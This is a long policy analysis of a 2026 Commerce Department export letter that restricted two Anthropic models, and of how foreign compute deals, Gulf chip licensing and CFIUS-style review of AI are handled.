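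The letter relied on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets Commerce require a license when someone might divert an item to military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The firm thought the models' reported abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign spies. But it is odd to use a rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence to cut off a user in Canada.

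Anthropic also probably exports nothing when the programmer in Toronto uses Fable 5. The request goes to a server, where the model runs and returns text, and the weights stay with the company. Commerce said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it, though Congress sometimes legislates just to remove a doubt.

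Now suppose the programmer moves to Seattle on a work visa. The deemed export rule could then apply. Under that rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner in America has legally exported it to the foreigner's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Anthropic does not release the technology to a user who never sees the weights, the source code or the model's design. Commerce wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology doesn't count as a release.

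Commerce's best answer is probably distillation, in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has accused Alibaba of doing this with almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. If access lets a rival copy much of what a model can do, granting it looks more like a transfer of technology. The essay in the Harvard Law Review replies with an analogy to ordinary software. The deemed export rule covers source code, which programmers can read, but not object code, which computers run, even though a skilled engineer can, with much effort, work back from object code to source code. The analogy seems right for an ordinary customer, who isn't distilling anything, but is weaker for a foreign lab distilling on an industrial scale. Commerce's letter covered both.

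Commerce could have relied on a narrower legal theory. Rozenshtein thinks the weights themselves fit export law best, but Anthropic's customers never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly have affected the company's foreign employees, including some who might have been needed to fix the problem. Commerce could also have argued that particular answers, such as working attack code, count as controlled technology. However, the letter named the models and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone develop. To justify banning all foreign use because of a few dangerous answers, Commerce would have had to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not be trusted, which would have depended on the disputed facts about the bypass.

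Despite these problems, Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible". He had filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its separate dispute with the Pentagon, so he wasn't inclined to give the administration the benefit of the doubt.

### Emergency powers and the major questions doctrine

If export law failed, the government might turn to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the President restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. The Treasury already uses that law to stop companies from providing some cloud services to Russia. But the Berman Amendment keeps the government from using it to control "informational materials", and lawyers can at least argue that this term covers a language model or the text it produces.

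The June letter could also fail under the Berman Amendment if a court decided that a hosted model is informational material. Commerce cited the Export Control Reform Act instead of the emergency law, but that Act does not let Commerce control items that the Berman Amendment protects. Export regulations also exempt published software, and the Harvard Law Review essay describes this exemption as a plausible way for Anthropic to avoid the controls. The exemption seems a poor fit for a model whose weights the company keeps secret.

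The major questions doctrine raises a broader objection. Under it, courts expect clear authorization from Congress before the executive branch decides questions of great economic or political consequence. Congress has never clearly authorized Commerce to decide who may use an AI model. Rasser calls the doctrine central to *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the February 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court struck down the administration's emergency tariffs.

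The answer may depend on whether a court looks at the letter or the theory behind it. The letter might not seem to raise a major question, since it restricted two models from one company for less than three weeks, and Congress has given Commerce wide discretion over sensitive technology. But Mayer Brown warns that if remote access is an export, Commerce could demand licenses from any American company that offers AI products through the cloud and has foreign users or staff. That would create a licensing system for much of an industry without a vote. Even so, Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cautions against assuming that the government would lose, since judges tend to give it leeway on national security.

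### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer based in San Jose, was the first company to challenge the letter in court. It makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers and built its platform on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. On June 23 it sued in federal court in Washington, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. It asked the judge to cancel the directive and said it would seek an order suspending enforcement in the meantime. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion also claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5.

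Anthropic did not join the suit. It was already in court against the Pentagon, and in this dispute it chose to negotiate and publicly thank the administration.

Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and no ruling in the case appears to have followed. The government can now argue that the case is moot because there is no directive left to cancel. Legion could answer that courts sometimes hear disputes that are likely to recur but always end too quickly for a judge to rule. It would have to show that it could plausibly be cut off again. The export control statute also exempts Commerce from the general law on court review of agency decisions, so Legion can't win just by showing that the directive was unreasonable. Legion argues instead that Commerce had no authority to issue it.

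### Was it retaliation?

Anthropic's dispute with the administration began months earlier, when the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. In February and March, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. The Pentagon's senior research official called Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, a liar with "a god-complex". When Commerce sent its letter in June, Hegseth celebrated, writing that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out.

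Other labs had models with advanced hacking abilities, but the government reportedly did not plan to put similar controls on them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that if the administration really thought such restrictions were lawful and necessary, it should have applied them to many more models.

Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic, though neither ruling was about the export letter. In August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government could not impose sweeping penalties on Anthropic mainly for criticizing the administration, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). A month later the federal appeals court in Washington rejected Anthropic's challenge under a different statute and found that Hegseth had stayed within his authority. Anthropic asked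 the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Other evidence suggests that the security concern was real. The complaint came from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic that stood to lose money if the company suffered. The administration had opposed wider civilian access to an earlier Mythos model before anyone found the bypass. Two weeks after the letter, officials asked OpenAI, which had made its own deal with the Pentagon, to hold back GPT-5.6. A plan to punish only Anthropic would not explain that request, although Anthropic had received an order. The Center for American Progress, which distrusts this administration, wrote that a different one might have done the same.

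So officials may have been sincerely worried about a company they also disliked, which would explain most of what happened. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, leaves open whether the order reflected a legitimate concern or a disproportionate response. Commerce could have ended much of the speculation by explaining publicly what the threat was, what Anthropic had to do about it and whether other developers should expect the same treatment.

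### What Ralls v. CFIUS requires

CFIUS law has already dealt with a company that lost its property without learning why. In 2012 Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon, near airspace that the Navy used for training. Ralls completed the purchase before notifying CFIUS. The committee ordered it to stop construction, and President Obama then ordered it to sell the projects, but the company never saw the evidence against it.

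In Ralls v. CFIUS (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the government had violated Ralls's right to due process. Before the President prohibited the company's deal, the government should have notified Ralls of the action, shown it the unclassified evidence behind the action and given it a chance to rebut that evidence. The government could keep classified evidence secret. The court also held that it could review the procedure, even though courts were barred from reviewing the President's decision.

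Ralls won the right to argue its case to the government, but the courts could not question whether its wind farms threatened national security. Ralls settled in 2015.

Anthropic would have had a reasonable argument under Ralls, because the letter lacked specifics and took effect before the company could respond in writing. But Anthropic would first have had to show that the letter took away property, such as the value of its contracts. That loss is less obvious than the one in Ralls, where the company had already bought the wind farms. Courts also let the government act first in a real emergency if it offers a hearing soon afterward, and the government might have argued that two weeks of talks amounted to one.

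The case may be more useful to Legion because the appeals court also held that Ralls's complaint about the committee's order was not moot, even though the President's order had replaced it after about two months. Legion's suit is in the same circuit, and the directive it challenges lasted only 18 days.

Ralls sets a minimum for an AI review. Commerce would probably have satisfied it by giving Anthropic the Amazon report, waiting for an answer, reading the tests on weaker models and then banning Fable 5 anyway, even if Anthropic was right about everything. To protect developers from bad decisions as well as unfair procedures, Congress would have to let a court examine the evidence, which it has not done for presidential decisions under CFIUS.

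### A review body, or no such power at all?

Rasser concludes that the country needs a standing agency. In June, no independent party is known to have checked Amazon's claim before Commerce acted on it, and Commerce imposed a worldwide license requirement when a patch might have been enough. An agency that had already tested Fable 5 could have compared the claim with its own results. Critics worry that companies would capture such an agency, but Rasser answers that the current system already depends on "which chief executive has which secretary's cell phone number".

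The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes the same events as the mandatory preclearance that Trump's executive order had disclaimed, applied to a disfavored company with even less process. People who share this view would naturally conclude that officials should not have the power to switch off models, and that a review law would make that power more secure.

Officials got the models shut down without a review law, which weakens this conclusion. Anthropic complied within hours, even though it disagreed with the directive and many lawyers doubted it was legal. If Congress declines to create a review agency, the Commerce Department can still send another letter. The legal doubts may have mattered later, since a pending lawsuit gave the government a reason to settle quickly. A clear statute would remove that pressure, so opponents of review would lose something if Congress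 passed one.

But Rasser's argument also has a problem. The government had tested Fable 5 before its release and still restricted it three days later. Earlier tests only help if officials have to consider the results when someone makes a new claim about the model, for example by explaining what has changed.

A review law would also have to address Commerce's existing power to issue export letters, because an official in a hurry could otherwise use one to bypass the new procedure. The July text of the FRONTIER Act tried to prevent this for catastrophic risks. The Center for American Progress goes further, proposing safeguards that would apply whichever law the government uses. Rasser's proposal doesn't take any power away from Commerce.

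Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases. Two days before the letter, Amodei called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. On the night of the shutdown, the company repeated that it supported giving the government this power if the process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

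### Would the proposed safeguards have helped in June?

Written findings would probably have helped the most. Officials would have had to state what the bypass allowed and why weaker models did not already allow it, and Anthropic could have responded on the first day instead of guessing. The Pentagon case suggests how useful such disclosure can be. Once the government had to give the court the record behind its actions, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) could describe that record as "slim". A finding that explained how to defeat the safeguards would need to stay confidential, but the company and a judge could still read it. Officials could still write a respectable finding to cover a bad motive, but that is harder to keep doing when the next company's model has the same flaw and is treated differently.

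Deadlines would not have ended the shutdown sooner. Under Rasser's timetable, if Amazon's claim had arrived on June 11, the agency would have had until June 14 to assess it. It could then have imposed a temporary order and taken until July 14 to issue a full written decision. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order served on June 12 could have lasted until July 27. The actual controls ended on June 30, before either deadline. A deadline protects a company against an order that drags on for months, especially if the order lapses automatically. In a case like this one, choosing a narrower remedy at the start would have mattered more.

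Courts are slower still. Anthropic filed an emergency motion against the Pentagon's designation on March 11, and the appeals court took four weeks to deny it. The full decision came 200 days after Anthropic's petition, even on an expedited schedule. A court working at that speed could not have helped Legion during an 18-day outage. It can rule on the legal theory behind an order, so that officials know whether they may use it again, and the prospect of having to defend an order may make them more careful. Both effects depend on how closely judges are willing to examine the government's reasons. When the appeals court denied the emergency motion in April, it stressed that it would not lightly override the Pentagon's judgment during an active military conflict.

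Fixed terms for the agency's leaders face the most serious legal obstacle. In late June, in Trump v. Slaughter, the Supreme Court ruled that the President can fire the heads of agencies that make rules, investigate companies and enforce the law, with an exception for the Federal Reserve. Ben Rossen, in another post that thezvi quotes, concluded that the leaders of a commission with power to license or pause AI models could not be protected from removal. Congress could still set fixed terms by law, but a President who wanted to delay a rival's model could fire any leader who refused to do it. Rasser's proposal for fixed terms, published three weeks after the ruling, does not mention the case.

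A body that only tested models and published its findings might partly avoid this problem, because it might have a better claim to independence than one that could ban them. Rasser treats evaluating models and acting on the results as separate problems, and the Court's reasoning, as Rossen describes it, concerns officials who exercise executive power. The President would still control the official who signs the order. But that official would have to act against a public finding by people whom the President could not so easily replace, and a court would have the finding before it.

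## How are foreign compute deals and lab partnerships reviewed, and what would change?

Compute deals and lab partnerships with foreign parties suit CFIUS-style review much better than model releases do, because intelligence agencies have a foreign party to investigate and the government has a transaction it can delay. The government already reviews many of these deals, but the agency in charge depends on whether shares, chips or money cross the border. A deal that moves none of them may get no review.

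| What the deal involves | Authority | Who decides | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign stake in a US company | CFIUS | The committee, or the President | Passive stakes, contracts without equity, businesses that a foreigner builds from scratch |
| American AI chips going abroad | Export controls | Commerce, with other departments | Chips that stay in one place and serve customers elsewhere |
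| American money going into a country of concern, such as China | Treasury's outbound program | The investor, under Treasury's rules | Investments in other countries, such as the United Arab Emirates (UAE) |
| Anything else | Negotiated assurances | Whoever negotiates them | Whatever the parties leave out |

Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official who heads CFIUS, said in June 2026 that AI was "top of mind" and mentioned data centers as a separate worry, MLex (2026) reported. But the committee usually has no jurisdiction when a foreign fund builds a new American data center instead of buying into an existing one, unless the site is near a sensitive facility. In his February 2025 investment policy, President Trump promised to seek more power over such projects when foreign adversaries are involved.

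Export licensing already works a little like CFIUS. Under a 1995 executive order, the State, Defense and Energy departments can review license applications sent to Commerce, and a department that disagrees can take the dispute as far as the President.

Treasury's outbound program took effect in January 2025 and involves much less review. It bars Americans from investing in certain Chinese companies that work on chips, quantum technology or AI, and requires them to notify Treasury of some other investments. Investors must decide for themselves whether a deal is banned or requires notice. One test for AI is whether the company's model took more than 10^25 operations to train. Congress wrote the program into law in December 2025 and extended it to countries such as Russia and Iran.

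### Microsoft's stake in G42

In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. The UAE's national security adviser oversees G42, according to Fortune's *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024), and the company had close ties with China's Huawei.

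No US agency had an obvious power to approve the investment. CFIUS reviews stakes in US businesses, and G42 is Emirati. The outbound program had not started and would not have covered the UAE. So Microsoft and G42 signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". Microsoft (2024) described it as an agreement between the two companies, developed in close consultation with the US and UAE governments. Microsoft wrote in a later post that it covers cybersecurity and physical security, export controls and technology transfer, data protection, responsible AI, and checks on customers.

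AGBI's *Cerebras IPO still in limbo over US fears on Abu Dhabi stake* (2025) gives a different account, in which G42 had to cut off Huawei and sign a national security agreement with the United States to get the investment cleared. Both accounts may describe the same arrangement, but if only the companies signed it and G42 broke its promises about customer checks, Washington might have no contract to enforce.

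The U.S. government would still control the chips. Microsoft expects to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE from 2023 to 2029, so the G42 shares are about a tenth of the total. Most of the money is for data centers, which are not much use without chips that Commerce has to license. Under President Biden, Microsoft obtained licenses to bring in the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved the equivalent of 60,400 more. An official unhappy with G42's conduct could refuse the next license, which is probably a stronger threat than anything in the assurance agreement.

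Neither of Microsoft's accounts of the agreement gives an end date, names a government agency to monitor it, or mentions a penalty. The agreement may have worked anyway, since G42 seems to have given up Huawei for it. But G42 badly needed American approval at the time, and it may not always need it.

Microsoft uses the chips to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. To run a model in Abu Dhabi, it presumably has to keep a copy of the model's weights there. That copy would be a much more attractive target for theft than the G42 shares, and it is not there because of the 2024 investment.

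### G42's stake in Cerebras

G42 was the buyer in its deal with Cerebras, a California AI chip designer, so this time CFIUS could review the transaction. G42 had bought about 1 percent of Cerebras for $40 million in 2021, according to Circuit's *Cerebras raises $5.5B ahead of Nasdaq debut in landmark IPO*. It then agreed to buy another $335 million of stock by April 2025, which would give it a stake of more than 5 percent. G42 also accounted for 83 percent of Cerebras's revenue in 2023, according to GovCon Wire's *Cerebras Likely to Delay Plans of Going Public*.

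The companies voluntarily notified CFIUS of the sale of voting shares. According to NBC Miami, they later switched to non-voting shares, argued that CFIUS no longer had anything to review, and withdrew their notice. AGBI, however, reported that they asked for permission to withdraw in September 2024 and that the committee was still considering the request in March 2025.

On March 31, 2025, Cerebras announced that it had resolved "all open issues" with CFIUS (Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025)). That was at least six months after the companies first disclosed the filing. Cerebras had been waiting for clearance before going public, and it raised $5.5 billion when it listed in 2026. CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether it imposed conditions or just accepted the argument about non-voting shares.

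The argument was reasonable, because non-voting shares need not carry any of the special rights that allow the committee to review a smaller stake. Heifetz and Grotto report that many investors keep their stakes below 10 percent because that is a relevant threshold for the committee's jurisdiction.

But G42 hardly needed votes to influence Cerebras. It provided 83 percent of the company's revenue, so it could have gotten its way by threatening to buy elsewhere, even if it had owned no shares. If the worry was that G42 might obtain Cerebras's technology, its shares probably mattered less than its purchases.

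Cerebras was also building AI data centers for G42, and it put the first ones in the United States. Chips that stay in California don't need an export license, even if the customer is in Abu Dhabi.

### The Gulf data centers

In May 2025 the United States and the UAE agreed to cooperate on AI and semiconductors. G42 is leading construction of a ten-square-mile data center campus in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco as partners. Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* says the agreement reportedly allowed the UAE 500,000 advanced chips a year, with 20 percent, or 100,000, for G42.

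The agreement did not replace export licenses, and Commerce issued them slowly. The first ones for Nvidia covered only data centers that American companies would operate and included nothing for G42, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. Commerce approved sales to G42 on November 19, 2025, according to Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*. It allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and Humain, a Saudi company, to buy the same number. A GB300 is several times as powerful as an A100, so each approval was far larger than Microsoft's in September, but G42's was only about a third of its reported annual quota.

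In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the Commerce Department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and promised to monitor compliance. The statement did not list the requirements, which the department was still discussing with the companies when it announced the approvals. The UAE's ambassador said that the first chips under the agreement arrived in May 2026, a year after the two governments reached the agreement.

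Then Commerce dropped most of the licensing. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule in effect since July 10, lets these buyers receive advanced chips in the UAE without a license:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

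Anthropic is not on the list, although it could apply or rent computing power from companies that are.

The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless they become American companies first. The rule does not specify what becoming American requires. G42 could move its registration to Delaware or sell itself to American shareholders, and only the sale would change who controls the chips. Missing the deadline might have little effect, because the companies could apply again through the rule's ordinary process.

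In that process the Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser. The rule gives no role to the Defense and Energy departments, which can object to an ordinary license. It also replaces review of each shipment with review of the buyer, so once a company is on the list, nobody has to judge whether a particular order, such as one for 50,000 chips, makes sense.

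The rule still requires a license for chips meant for a company headquartered in China or for certain military and intelligence uses, and Commerce stations an export control officer in the UAE. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reported in July that critics feared G42 could rent its computing power to Beijing. That worry was fair at the time, because a Chinese customer can use a chip without owning it.

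### The diffusion rule and its replacements

An earlier rule would have handled the Gulf very differently. On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, Commerce issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It required a license to send the most advanced AI chips almost anywhere, with easier terms for close allies and limits on how much most other countries could buy.

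It also put the weights of some advanced closed models under export control, as Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains. The threshold was 10^26 operations, the same as the senators', and open-weight models were exempt. This was the closest the government has come to reviewing where a lab keeps its models. A company that wanted to copy its newest model to a data center abroad would have had to check whether it needed permission, even if the deal involved no sale of shares.

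On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the diffusion rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement "in the future" (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*). Fourteen months later, it had neither formally rescinded the rule nor replaced it, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). After moving the UAE to a more favorable country list, Commerce relied on the rule's worldwide license requirement to keep controlling chips bound for the country. Companies therefore had to know both what the rule said and which parts of it Commerce had decided to enforce.

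So a control on model weights was still on the books in June 2026, unenforced, when Commerce went after Anthropic with other provisions.

Commerce issued the replacement in parts. In January 2026 it stopped presuming it would deny licenses to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, and began to judge each application separately (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026)). Exporters must certify that the United States has enough supply, have a third party in the United States test the chips, check their customers and guard against remote misuse (Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). On May 31 Commerce confirmed that subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a license wherever they are (Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5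 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026)). The UAE rule followed in July, and a rule on remote access in November. None of these measures appears to control model weights.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

Until November, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could often rent them. The seller needed a license if the company's own subsidiary in Singapore ordered the chips, but generally not if an independent Singaporean company ordered them and rented them to the same Chinese customer. The exception was when the seller had reason to know that the customer would train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* describes the new rule as an attempt to end this.

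Commerce worked on the rule for a long time and released it after a scandal. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November over ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean data center business that Nvidia supplied. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) oddly states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. So other departments can override Commerce on chips when they care enough, even without a committee, though it seems to have taken a scandal for them to do so.

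Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two main changes. Advanced chips need a license if they are for a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. They also need a license to enter Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is American and the exporter reports the sale. The law firm gives November 19 as the effective date. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported a 90-day wait, which may apply only to parts of the rule.

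The first change probably covers the Gulf too, because it restricts how chips are used, and the July rule exempts G42 from license requirements based on destination but not from controls based on use. If it does cover the Gulf, Commerce has addressed much of what worried Mattone's critics, at least on paper.

Enforcement will be hard. If a data center in Kuala Lumpur that bought its chips in 2025 takes on a Chinese customer in 2027, nothing crosses a border at that point. Commerce could treat the new customer as a change of end use, which its regulations count as a transfer, but it would first have to find out about the customer. Because the rule works through exports, it also does little about a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia.

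### Deals that nobody reviews

Gulf governments own stakes in the leading American labs. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, joined funding rounds at OpenAI in October 2024 and at xAI that December, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic in 2025. If such a stake is small and brings no special rights, CFIUS probably can't review it, though it may be harmless. But MGX also wants American chips, and in one sentence of the July rule, Commerce says it "intends to favorably review" applications for chips and servers that involve MGX. The officials who read those applications have no duty to consider MGX's stakes in the labs.

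Access agreements without equity are a larger gap. Suppose a foreign government pays an American lab to run its newest model in a local data center and to give the government's engineers early versions. CFIUS would have no share purchase to review. If Commerce requires a license for the chips, it could attach security conditions to that license, but an approved buyer in the UAE wouldn't need one. The model weights could be exported under a control that Commerce isn't enforcing, or under no control at all.

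The same gap can leave cooperation with allied governments unprotected. Britain's AI Security Institute tests American models before their release, which most people would want to encourage. This testing involves no investment or chips, and it probably isn't an export if the institute uses the model on the lab's own servers. No law clearly stops a lab from sharing an unreleased model with an ally, but no law protects the arrangement either, and the June directive cut off the British testers in the middle of their work. The governments continued to cooperate in other ways. Woodward and Rogoyski report that on July 23 the institute and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Cooperation was easier in that case because the model's weights were about to be released to everyone.

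It seems strange that the Emirati armed forces have standing permission to receive advanced chips while British safety testers have no comparable permission to use unreleased American models. The Commerce Department could fix this without action by Congress. It already has a list of approved chip buyers in the UAE, and it could publish a similar list of allied testing institutes that may use unreleased models, with security terms and a notice period before any cutoff.

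### Bills and proposals

Congress has worked mostly on chips and remote access:

| Bill | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology | Passed the House in January; does not appear to have become law |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Give Congress 30 days to block licenses for advanced chip sales to China and other adversaries | Cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January; does not appear to have become law |
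| Cloud Security Act | Let cloud companies report suspected misuse to Commerce | Introduced in June |
| Husted–Warner package | Four bills on export controls, China's AI capabilities and espionage | Introduced in August |
| New chip export bill | Tighten controls after the Nvidia scandal | Members were still discussing it in late November |

The Cloud Security Act is the mildest of these proposals. Its sponsors, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, want to stop adversaries from "renting what they can't buy", but reporting would be voluntary, according to NewKerala's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). S. 5616 would have made cloud providers check on their foreign customers, and providers that don't check will have little to report.

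One of the four bills from Senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner would require the government to assess China's chips, data centers, models and attempts to evade export controls every year (Prokerala's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026)). A reviewer could use the assessment to judge whether the restrictions work, though it would not itself restrict any deal.

Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reported on November 24 that many Republicans, possibly enough to override a veto, were signaling support for tighter chip controls. The bill with the most momentum may not have been written yet, and anger at Nvidia may fade before there is a text to vote on.

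These proposals would control more items and uses without creating a CFIUS for compute deals, so each agency would still review only its own part of a transaction. Suppose an Emirati fund buys 3 percent of an American lab, pays for the lab's data center in Abu Dhabi and becomes its biggest customer there. The stake may be too small for CFIUS, and the chips may qualify for the license-free list. No agency would have to assess the fund's combined influence as investor, landlord and customer, which a committee would be well suited to do. For a committee to do so, Congress would have to let CFIUS or a similar body review large compute deals and access agreements even when they involve no equity.

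Think tanks have proposed smaller changes. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls for a clear roadmap for chip exports to the Gulf and discusses making the security requirements for G42 and Humain public. Heifetz and Grotto want CFIUS to publish anonymized versions of its decisions on which deals it may review, and to be less strict with investors from allied countries. The current exemption covers only Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, and its conditions are so complicated that investors rarely use it.

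### Would a wider review make things worse?

A single company can face several reviews in a short time. Within about two years, G42 negotiated assurances with Microsoft, went through CFIUS review over Cerebras and sought export licenses for its own chips. A new compute review would be a fourth process covering many of the same questions about the same company.

A wider review would also impose costs on companies whose deals the government never reviews. Heifetz and Grotto think that the largest cost of CFIUS probably comes from the thousands of companies that pay lawyers to find out whether the rules apply to them. A vague new category, such as "significant AI partnerships", would lead every startup with a foreign customer to consult a lawyer. A high threshold in chips or dollars would avoid most of that cost, and so would letting companies submit one file for both the CFIUS and export reviews.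 With those changes, a wider review might mean less paperwork for a company like G42, although governments usually add a process without removing one.

Another worry is that foreign buyers will turn to other suppliers. Huang made this argument about China, saying that a ban would give the market to Chinese chipmakers. He had a financial interest in selling chips, but he may still be right. The argument is stronger in friendly countries under the November rule, because a Malaysian data center company now needs a license for chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can import without one. Commerce has also tried to discourage the use of Chinese chips, warning in May 2025 that using certain Huawei chips risks violating American export controls.

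Allies' threat to leave is fairly weak for the most advanced systems. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI, so anyone who leaves the United States has to turn to China or accept something worse. They advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access, pool their resources and keep open-weight models as a hedge. Open-weight models are becoming a better hedge. In the joint British and American tests, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. A country that can manage without the best model can already leave, and each sudden cutoff gives it more reason to do so. Predictable terms would probably do more to keep allies than lenient terms that could be cancelled by the next letter.

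The Middle East Institute makes a different case for selling chips to the Gulf, arguing that the United States needs partners abroad to build more computing power than China. This works only as long as the partnerships last. A data center in Abu Dhabi adds to American strength if American companies can keep using it, and the chips would be hard to take back if those companies lost access.

The most serious objection is that commercial interests enter into the security decision. The UAE rule justifies better treatment with security reasons, namely Emirati help against Iran and the country's own export controls, but it also cites more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) recounts that MGX had used a digital currency from a company affiliated with the Trump family for a $2 billion investment in the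 crypto exchange Binance. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule. There is no public evidence that the investment bought the sentence favoring MGX, but the rule gives no reason for that sentence, so nobody can rule it out. China got similar treatment in a sense, because Trump announced that the government would take 25 percent of H200 chip sales a month before the Commerce Department relaxed its policy on those chips.

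A committee would not automatically prevent this kind of bargaining. The government used CFIUS to get a veto over decisions at U.S. Steel, which looks a lot like bargaining, and the President can overrule the committee's members. But a committee would make bargaining more awkward, because the Defense Department would have to agree to each concession or record why it didn't. Heifetz and Grotto suggest that CFIUS impose conditions only if the deputy secretaries of the lead agencies agree that they are necessary and narrowly tailored to a security risk. The same test would suit concessions. If Commerce had needed the Defense Department's signature to promise MGX a favorable review, officials would at least have had to record what the country was getting in return.

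## Would review take too long?

The length of the review was in dispute before President Trump signed the 2026 executive order, which set it at 30 days. According to BGR, the draft he rejected in May would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives argued a longer window would slow product releases.

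A lab could probably fit a 30-day review into its normal schedule if it handed over the model while still running its own tests. A 90-day review would be much harder to fit, because some major releases in 2026 were less than 90 days apart. But CFIUS's record suggests that the legal time limit matters less than when it starts to run and what can interrupt it.

### How long CFIUS takes

In its annual report to Congress for 2025, CFIUS counted 207 full notices of deals within its jurisdiction. It opened an investigation into 114 of them, or 55 percent. The other 93 ended in the first stage, three of them because the parties withdrew.

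The median case that closed in the first stage took 45 days, and the median case that closed in an investigation took 91. The legal limits are 45 and 90 days, though a deadline that falls on a weekend moves to the next business day. The committee tends to use all the time it has, and an AI office with 90 days would probably do the same.

Declarations, the short form, follow the same pattern. The committee assessed 140 of them in a median of exactly 30 days. It cleared 92, asked for a full notice in 36 cases and could not decide in 11. Those 36 companies had to go through the longer review as well.

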